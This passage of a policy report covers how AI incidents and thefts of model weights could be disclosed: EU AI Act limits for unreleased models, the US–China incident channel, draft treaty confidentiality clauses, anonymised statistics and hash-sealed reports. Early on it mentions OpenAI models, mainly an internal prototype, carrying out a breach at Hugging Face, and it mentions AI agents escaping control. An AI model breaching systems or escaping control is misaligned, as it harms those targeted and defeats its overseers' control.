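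OpenAI itself wanted clearer rules. PYMNTS, relaying Reuters, reported that OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended AI behaviour, and that the company was working with dozens of regulators worldwide. Without a standard, each regulator might receive a different account of the same incident, and someone with access to several could piece together details the company had left out of each.

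### Models that nobody has released

Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible reason is that Article 55's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, as The Next Web explains. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, was also involved, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

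This limit could matter even more for a theft of weights. Thieves may target a developer's most capable model, which is often unreleased. If Article 55 does not cover that model, the Code's five-day deadline may not apply either, because the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act. The AI Office could then learn of the theft only if the developer volunteered the information or an intelligence service passed it on, and the laboratories most in need of a warning might not get one from the Office.

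## The US–China channel for AI incidents

AI reporting laws direct incident reports to a regulator or to the developer's own government. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel through which either government could notify the other of such incidents. This channel is the hardest setting in which to report stolen weights, because the recipient is a rival and may be the suspected thief.

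### From the proposal to the summit

President Trump and President Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) gives the fullest account.

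信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* relays an interview in which Bessent gave examples of the risks he wanted to discuss: AI agents that escape control, and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace. This list would cover a criminal gang that copied a model's weights, but not a foreign intelligence service that did the same. An informal list is weak evidence, but Bessent seems to have been thinking of dangers that both governments face rather than dangers they pose to each other.

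Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the Chinese State Council's version, which is almost identical but refers to "AI incidents" and places the next round of talks "in" November rather than "by" November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident.

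The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a stolen model attacked a military network, it isn't obvious which of the two channels should carry the warning.

China's commerce ministry says the first round of the AI dialogue took place within US–China trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trade officials at least know each other and meet often. But they would need technical staff to understand a breach notice, and a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

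### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. He expected the talks in Shenzhen the following week to cover testing models before release as well, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that he hoped to build the channel with China, which suggests that it was not yet working (*贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*, 2026).

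Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its own session there. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary, reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no comment from him on the incident channel.

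The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A treaty with binding confidentiality rules therefore looks unlikely for now. A short protocol between the two governments would fit the American position more easily, and the leaders have another chance to discuss one at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

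The table lists what the governments have made public about the channel. It draws on Bessent's remarks, the September announcements and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | In September, incidents that could threaten national security; in November, serious incidents involving a government's own models | What makes an incident serious, and whether a theft counts before anyone misuses the model |
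| Staffing | Nothing | Which office answers, and whether someone is there at night |
| Content | Either government should be able to send a swift notice | What the notice must contain and what the sender may leave out |
| Confidentiality | Nothing in either announcement | Who may read a notice and what the recipient may do with it |
| Response | Nothing | What the recipient should do after an alert |

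Some thefts would fit only one of Bessent's two descriptions of the trigger. For example, if American intelligence learned that thieves had taken weights from a laboratory in Japan, the theft could threaten national security but would not involve an American model.

The US–China channel has no published withholding clause, handling clause or release trigger. The two governments may have agreed on some of these privately. Unless they have, a sender can withhold anything it likes and must assume that the recipient's intelligence services will read and use what it sends.

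### Whether the channel needs trust

Sun Chenghao, who studies international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the channel could work without trust. He told Lim and Kok that the two sides need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. Agreed contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would then help them establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, before one side misjudges the other.

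George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, is less optimistic. He considers the New York meeting a success but expects substance "only after mutual trust is built". He and Sun may have different kinds of message in mind. Sun's argument is convincing for a message such as a denial of responsibility for an attack, which can be useful even between enemies because the recipient can check it against other evidence and loses little by hearing it. Chen's caution is convincing when a message would give details of an unfixed flaw. If American and Chinese laboratories run the same flawed software, they have the sort of common vulnerability Sun describes, but either government could also use the flaw to break into the other's laboratories.

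Even simple messages may fail if the two sides understand them differently. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident and a shared understanding of how to respond. One side could then mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he expected distrust to slow even these.

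Manoj Harjani, who researches AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, agrees with Sun that the mechanism would be easy to set up, but doubts whether the governments will use it well. Their record gives some support to his doubt. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts because nobody answered the lines. A better message format would not have helped. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for making communication a habit before anything goes wrong. Regular test messages and occasional notices of minor incidents would be an easy way to start.

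Lim and Kok also note that the plan gives companies no role, and Harjani expects firms in both countries to keep seeking an advantage whatever the governments agree. Leaving companies out is a practical problem when model weights are stolen, because the developer holds most of the evidence, the maker of the compromised software has to write the fix, and other laboratories have to disconnect that software. A warning doesn't protect these companies if it stays between the Treasury and a Chinese vice-premier's office.

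### Why tell a rival at all

State A, the hypothetical victim which knows of the theft only through a secret source, could leave the rival off the list of states it notifies. Its best reason to include the rival is the danger of misunderstanding. If somebody used the stolen model to attack hospitals in the rival state, investigators there might recognise the model and conclude that State A was responsible. If State A had already reported the loss, they would have another explanation to consider. State A would need only to identify the model and report that a copy is missing, without giving any details of methods.

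The rival might not believe the notice, because a government could invent a theft as an excuse for an attack by its own hackers. Technical traces would make the notice more credible, but State A wants to keep those from a suspected thief. An international body could examine the evidence and vouch for it, as Carnegie and Carson describe for nuclear intelligence, but the two governments have not announced such an arrangement. A notice is somewhat more believable if it arrives before any attack.

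But the notice could lead a guilty rival to the source. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is the thief, *B* the benefit of warning an innocent rival, and *S* the harm from losing the source. Suppose State A loses the source whenever it notifies a guilty rival, and never when it notifies an innocent one. It should then send the notice when (1 − *q*) × *B* is greater than *q* × *S*, or equivalently, when *q* is less than *B* / (*B* + *S*).

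If the source is worth four times as much as the warning, State A should notify the rival only if the chance that the rival is guilty is below 20%. The warning becomes much more valuable once attacks with the stolen model begin. If its value, *B*, rises to equal the source's value, *S*, the threshold rises to 50%. Nobody could measure these quantities reliably, but the formula shows why the same government might reasonably stay silent at first and notify the rival a few days later, after attacks begin.

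State A can also reduce *S* by telling the developer where to look in its old records for traces of the intruder. If its staff find any, State A can base its notice on that evidence, which gives the thief less reason to suspect an informant. But the search may take days, and a clever thief may remember that it left no trace in the place the notice mentions.

### The notice, part by part

The table assumes that the rival is one of several states whose laboratories run the flawed software, and that State A cannot rule out the rival as the thief.

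| Part of the notice | What State A could send the rival | What the rival could send back |
|---|---|---|
| Fact and date of the loss | That a copy is missing, with a rough date, once the developer has its own evidence or attacks have begun | Confirmation that a named official has read the notice |
| The model and its dangerous abilities | The model's name and the misuse to prepare for | Reports of attacks that look like the model's work |
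| Whether the leak is contained | Only that copies may be outside the developer's control | Whether it has found and shut down a copy on its territory |
| Method details: the product's name and advice to disconnect it | Both, but through the software's maker | Confirmation that its laboratories have acted |
| Technical traces of the intruder | A fingerprint of the stolen files; no network addresses | Any matches in its data centres |
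| Weaknesses still open: the exact flaw | Nothing until a tested fix is out | Nothing |
| Defences in place | Nothing | Nothing |
| How the victim detected the theft | Nothing | Nothing |

The hardest decision is whether to name the product. The rival's laboratories need the name as much as anyone's, and a second theft from one of them would put another dangerous model in a thief's hands. But the rival's hackers could start searching the product for the flaw the same evening. If the maker sends all its customers the same advice within the same hour, State A does not have to mention the theft or single out the rival. A thief that sees its way in being closed will still suspect something. State A also cannot count on keeping the exact flaw from the rival. If the rival is China and the maker falls under the Chinese two-day reporting rule, the maker may send the ministry a description of the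 flaw.

Technical traces call for more caution here than in a notice to friendly response teams. Network addresses would show a guilty rival which parts of its operation State A had found. A fingerprint of the weight files reveals nothing about the investigation and lets data centres search for the copy, but it can identify only an exact copy because changing a single number in a file changes the fingerprint.

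State A learns something important if the rival reports finding a copy and shutting it down, and lets the developer examine the files. It can conclude very little if a suspected thief says it found nothing. Even an innocent rival may be unwilling to say how thoroughly it searched, because this would reveal how much it can see inside its own data centres.

The exchange of theft notices between the United States and China would probably be lopsided. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so no one needs to steal them. American developers mostly keep their best weights secret, so the United States would have more thefts to report and less to gain from China's reports. The channel's wider scope is useful because China could respond to a theft notice with a warning about a runaway AI agent, which the United States would want just as much.

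### The public advisory of 8 September

On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent proposed the channel, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA issued a public advisory about distillation campaigns, which take a model's abilities in a different way, by training another model on its answers. The advisory named six Chinese firms, and the targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet. China called the accusation "groundless".

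Lim and Kok describe the method only in outline, as taking the output of American models. This hardly helps an imitator, because distillation is a standard technique that AI developers use on their own models. It also hardly helps a developer trying to stop distillation, who needs details of the campaigns, such as how the firms obtained accounts, how they divided questions among those accounts and what exposed the firms.

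Those details would best show how the agencies balanced the two risks. Publishing them would help smaller developers and companies that resell access to models, which may lack security teams. It would also show the accused firms which habits to change, so each sign of a campaign could become less useful as soon as it was published. The agencies could reduce this problem by sharing the signs privately with developers and publishing only the general warning. Either way, exposure risk matters more than copycat risk, since almost anyone in the field already knows how to distil a model.

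In the advisory, the agencies judged that the campaigns had probably taken place with "Chinese government awareness", which may have revealed more than any description of the technique. A reader in Beijing would want to know the basis for that judgement and might start looking for an intercepted message or an informant. The agencies gave less away by stating a probability than they would have by describing a particular conversation. State A faces the same problem with any sentence about who knew of the theft, and it can omit such sentences because laboratories do not need them to protect themselves.

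The advisory would be a poor model for a notice about State A's flaw. Developers can respond to distillation by closing accounts or limiting the number of questions, without waiting for another company's fix. A public notice that named the flawed product would alert capable attackers before the maker could offer its users any protection.

The two governments kept talking after the accusations became public. Before the May summit, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports, but the leaders still agreed to hold a dialogue. In September, they agreed on the channel less than three weeks after the advisory. Chen thinks later meetings could take up distillation itself.

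## Proposed confidentiality rules for AI agreements and shared incident reports

The United States and China have published no confidentiality rules for their incident channel, but researchers have drafted some for a far more ambitious agreement between them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty under which the two countries would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as an extinction risk, and they acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist. The treaty's confidentiality clauses are still worth studying because they are meant for rivals who would inspect each other's data centres.

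### What the draft agreement would protect

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would run it day to day. The Technical Body's Information Consolidation division would receive the intelligence that member states gather about forbidden AI projects. This body would also receive whistleblower reports and states' declarations, such as registers of their AI chips.

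Article X requires the division to take precautions to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets" and other confidential information it receives. The only precaution it specifies is maintaining secure and confidential reporting channels, which people may use anonymously. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA's similar duty as a precedent and note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but their draft sets none for the division's staff.

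Under the proposed rules, inspectors who visit a suspected site may pass to the Executive Council only information pertinent to the agreement. Inspectors who approve a training run may not take data or storage devices out of the building. The Technical Body's staff may see code and training data only under supervision, with a log of who viewed what. After a breach of model weights, State A could use a similar arrangement and let a few foreign experts read the developer's records on site. The experts could then check State A's account without taking away a description of the flaw.

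The only leak the draft expressly treats as a violation is revealing a protected whistleblower's identity. The Executive Council could respond by calling for sanctions or making the offending state give up AI hardware. No equivalent rule covers leaking an unfixed software flaw, although that could lead to the theft of other laboratories' models.

A later paragraph of the same article undoes much of this protection. The Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, including inspection results, so whatever the inspectors decide to pass on will reach both governments. This makes sense for chip registers, since neither rival would trust a body that could hide evidence of cheating, but it would be dangerous for theft notices. If Japan described an unfixed flaw to the division, two of the governments best able to exploit it would also receive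 the description. An intelligence service that wanted to protect a source from either government would be wise not to send the division anything.

### Weight theft under the draft

The draft does not require a state to report a weight theft. The closest provision requires a state to report any training run it discovers above certain limits. For models that predate the agreement, the limit on further training is 10^23 operations, which would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips more than two months. A thief would normally need far less computing to remove a stolen model's safeguards, and running the model does not count as training.

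This omission is understandable in a treaty about stopping new models, but the treaty would also create a new target for theft. The Technical Body could demand copies of the models whose training it monitors, including the finished weights. Most of these would be less capable than today's frontier models, because the draft bans new training above 10^24 operations. The draft requires the body to maintain "robust security practices" but not to warn a model's owner if someone breaks in.

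The draft also has no withholding clause. This matters little while reporting a theft is voluntary, because a state can leave out whatever it likes. If negotiators added a duty to report thefts and changed nothing else, State A would be worse off than under Article 6 of the nuclear convention (CPPNM).

| Question | CPPNM Article 6 | The 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What must the recipient protect? | Information that a party receives in confidence | Any confidential information that reaches the division |
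| What may the sender leave out? | Information covered by a national-law, state-security or physical-protection ground | No clause |
| Who else may receive it? | Third parties, with the sender's consent (under the 2005 Amendment) | The United States and China in every case; others in some cases |
| May a recipient use it against someone? | No express ban | No express ban |
| What happens after a leak? | No penalty in the article | Action by the Executive Council if the leak identifies a whistleblower |

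Article XIII, on tests of AI models, comes closest to setting a condition for releasing information. The Technical Body may share detailed information with states or the public if its Director-General thinks this "may be necessary" to reduce the chance of human extinction from AI. This threshold is low despite the gravity of the subject, and the article does not require anyone to consult the developer or the maker of an affected program. Any member of the Executive Council can veto the Technical Body's decisions, but a veto would help little once a flaw's description was online.

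An agreement that covered theft would do better to take its withholding clause and consent rule from the CPPNM and its rules for on-site access from the draft. It would also need to exempt theft notices from the duty to share everything with the United States and China.

### Taking secrets out of the report

Another approach is to put fewer secrets in the report, which reduces reliance on recipients to protect them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach for attacks on AI agents, drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry. Reconstructing such an attack may require the agent's messages, its reasoning, the tools it used and everything it read or wrote. Much of that is confidential, so the paper distinguishes the evidence an organisation should keep from the part it should disclose.

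This distinction also protects against attackers who might break into a system just to make its owner reveal secrets in the required incident report. If a thief expected State A's notice to list the developer's defences, even a failed theft might be worthwhile. If an AI agent helps to write the report, an attacker could also trick it into including something confidential.

For reports that many people will read, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing free text with fixed categories. Each category must be narrow enough to be informative but broad enough to cover a good number of incidents. If the categories are too narrow, an unusual combination of them can identify a victim the report doesn't name.

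They cite European aviation as a working system. The law there requires authorities to remove identifying details from reports of safety incidents and protects those who report from punishment. They contrast this with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fear of exposing intellectual property has led to under-reporting. Aviation shows that a duty to report can coexist with protection for the person reporting. But it is easier to hide the source of a report in aviation, where many flights resemble one another, than in frontier AI, where, as Gekker and colleagues point out, a few private laboratories do most of the leading development.

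### Why anonymity is weak among five developers

Suppose only five developers have frontier models, and an outsider initially thinks each is equally likely to be the victim of a reported theft. Three keep their models entirely in their own data centres. The other two rent machines from cloud providers, and only one of those two has an unreleased model.

| What the anonymous report contains | Developers that fit | Outsider's chance of naming the victim |
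|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights through an outside company's product or service | 5 | 20% |
| Theft of weights through a rented cloud provider | 2 | 50% |
| Theft of an unreleased model's weights through a rented cloud provider | 1 | 100% |

The category "rented cloud provider" alone rules out three of the five developers, which leaves an outsider a 50% chance of guessing the victim. Of the two that remain, the developer that was not robbed knows this and can name the victim with certainty. Three well-chosen yes-or-no details are always enough to identify one of five candidates, while an outsider could need eight to identify one of the 145 states that take part in the IAEA's trafficking database.

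The broadest category hides the victim but hardly helps other laboratories, because they all depend on some outside company. They would learn something useful from the phrase "rented cloud provider", which would also nearly identify the victim. Requiring every published category to contain at least ten incidents would avoid this problem, but nothing about weight theft would be published for years.

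Removing the victim's name also does not reduce the risk of copycat attacks, because an anonymous report that explains an unfixed flaw is as useful to an intruder as one that names the victim. In State A's case, the source is more sensitive than the developer's identity, because the thief already knows who the developer is and would be looking for the source.

### Totals and statistical noise

Publishing only totals is safer, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the publication rules can use false reports to get around them. Suppose a regulator publishes a category only once it has three reports. A rival developer could report two invented thefts. If the category appears in the next table, the rival learns that somebody else has reported a real one. The regulator could reduce this risk by checking reports before counting them.

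Differential privacy is a more rigorous defence. The publisher adds random noise to each total, so that readers cannot tell with confidence whether any single incident is in the data. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of reports that differ by one incident, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the published figure. *M* satisfies differential privacy with parameter *ε* if, for every set of possible results *S*,

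P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*),

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. A small *ε* means that the figure looks much the same with or without the incident. For a simple count, the publisher can achieve this with noise from a Laplace distribution, which on average moves the figure up or down by 1/*ε*.

With *ε* = 1, the published count of the 236 incidents that states reported to the IAEA's database in 2025 would typically be off by one, which is too small an error to matter. The same error would matter for thefts of frontier models, where the true count may be zero or one. The next table is based on a hypothetical outsider who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a theft occurred and treats any published count above 0.5 as a sign that one did.

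| *ε* | Highest confidence the outsider can reach that a theft happened | How often the outsider's guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

At a setting of 0.1, the published count is almost useless, and at 3 it hides very little. No setting can conceal a single theft and still let readers learn that it happened. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly point out that rare combinations of categories either identify someone or are lost in the noise. The technique would work much better for common incidents, such as attempts to trick AI agents, than for thefts of frontier model weights.

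### Different versions for different readers

Pustozerova and colleagues also suggest varying the detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for researchers who need to reproduce the incident, or for a court. This suits State A better than anonymity because the recipients of its reports need different information. TLP labels can mark who should get each version, but someone still has to decide what each version includes.

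A proposal about a different kind of secret suggests that a useful version of an incident report may need to contain little. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber weapons. The committee would receive the scope of the targets, the foreseeable side effects and confirmation that officials had completed the required reviews, but not the underlying classified evidence. The public would get a redacted summary.

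Officials can confirm a review that never took place, so Malik and colleagues would let the committee question the reviewers in closed session, since a false account is harder to sustain under follow-up questions than in a written statement. They know of no direct test of this idea. They also looked at oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today, so a state planning several versions should first check that each recipient can legally accept the version meant for it.

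State A could adapt the closed session by letting a few experts acceptable to both sides question the developer's security team and then vouch for the notice. This would work only if the team had found its own evidence of the theft. Otherwise, the experts' questions would soon lead to the intelligence source.

### Sealing a report with a hash

Readers of a shortened report may suspect that the sender will later change the full version to suit itself. A cryptographic hash of the full version can reveal any such change. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly recover the file from its string or find two files with the same string.

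Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a system of this kind for arms control. In its simplest form, State A would use it as follows:

1. State A writes the full report and stops editing it.
2. It adds a long random number of its own. Without this, a reader could guess short entries. If the file contained only the victim's name, anyone could hash the names of the five developers and see which one matched.
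3. It adds another random number, which the recipient has just supplied. This later shows that State A made the hash after receiving that number, and not months earlier.
4. It computes the hash of the whole file and sends it to the recipient, or publishes it, while keeping the file secret.
5. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it releases the file with the random numbers. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the original.

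To cheat, a sender would have to prepare two different reports with the same hash. For a sound 256-bit function, this takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer can make. But functions weaken with age, and researchers have produced two different PDF documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions so that the seal stays secure as long as one of them does. Each rival can then contribute a function it trusts.

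With a single hash, State A must reveal the whole notice or none of it. Philippe and colleagues avoid this by using a Merkle tree, which would suit State A's eight-part notice. State A hashes each part separately, with its own random number. It then joins the eight hashes in pairs and hashes each pair to get four, repeating this to get two and then a single top hash, which it sends out. To show a laboratory the date of the loss, for example, State A supplies that part, its random number and three of the other hashes. The laboratory can then recompute the top hash and confirm that the date was in the original notice, without learning anything about the other seven parts.

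If every notice used the same eight headings, recipients would also know that the sender had sealed something under each one, which could be an ordinary account or just the words "not included". So a sealed entry on how the victim detected the theft would not hint at an informant the way a visible redaction might.

### Uses in arms control and AI verification

Philippe and colleagues developed the method for talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites, but such a list could also be used to choose targets. Under their plan, North Korea would seal an entry for each of about 150,000 points on a map, nearly all of them empty, and open the entries one by one as talks progressed. If American intelligence suspected an undeclared site, North Korea could open that entry to prove whether it had declared the site from the start.

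*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the idea to tracking individual warheads. Each movement would add a sealed entry, with a mathematical proof that the movement followed the treaty's rules. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, and its developers demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023. For AI agreements, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and check it.

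These are designs and a prototype, but sealed reports of software flaws are already in use. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes for flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software, and releases the details of each flaw after its disclosure period closes. State A would do much the same with its description of the flaw. By Anthropic's count, maintainers have fixed 629 of the flaws it reported.

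### What a hash proves

If the hashes match, the report is the one that State A sealed, and it existed by the time State A sent the hash. A match does not show that the report was true or complete, because a false or incomplete report would also match its own hash. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any such system depends on accurate underlying data. In the North Korean plan, inspectors would visit the sites to check the entries.

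Verifiers of AI agreements may also be able to check a claim by re-running computing work that a state has declared. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), this should show that the declared work produces the claimed result, and that nobody could feasibly have faked the declaration without doing the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes as a major drawback that the checkers need access to extremely sensitive code. Nobody can re-run a theft this way, though. Experts could test whether the flaw in State A's report lets an intruder in, but a successful test would show only that the thief could have used that route.

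State A could also cheat by sealing two reports, one blaming a dishonest employee and the other a foreign government, and later opening whichever suited it. An agreement should therefore allow only one registered hash per incident, with any correction sealed as a dated addition. A hash also does not force State A to open the report, so the agreement would need to specify an event or a final date that requires its release.

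Sealing a report also creates a risk for the sender. If a spy steals the file and its random numbers, the published hash proves that the stolen copy is genuine, so State A can no longer dismiss it as a forgery. State A should therefore leave its source out of the sealed report and write "not included" under that heading.

A hash cannot warn a laboratory, so State A would still have to send its advice to disconnect the product. The hash would be most useful with a suspicious rival. If State A reported the theft only after someone had used the stolen model in an attack, a hash sent weeks earlier would show that State A had not invented the theft afterwards as an excuse. To avoid revealing that something had happened, State A could send the rival a hash every week, usually of an empty file. The rival could still argue that State A had planned the attack and prepared an alibi.
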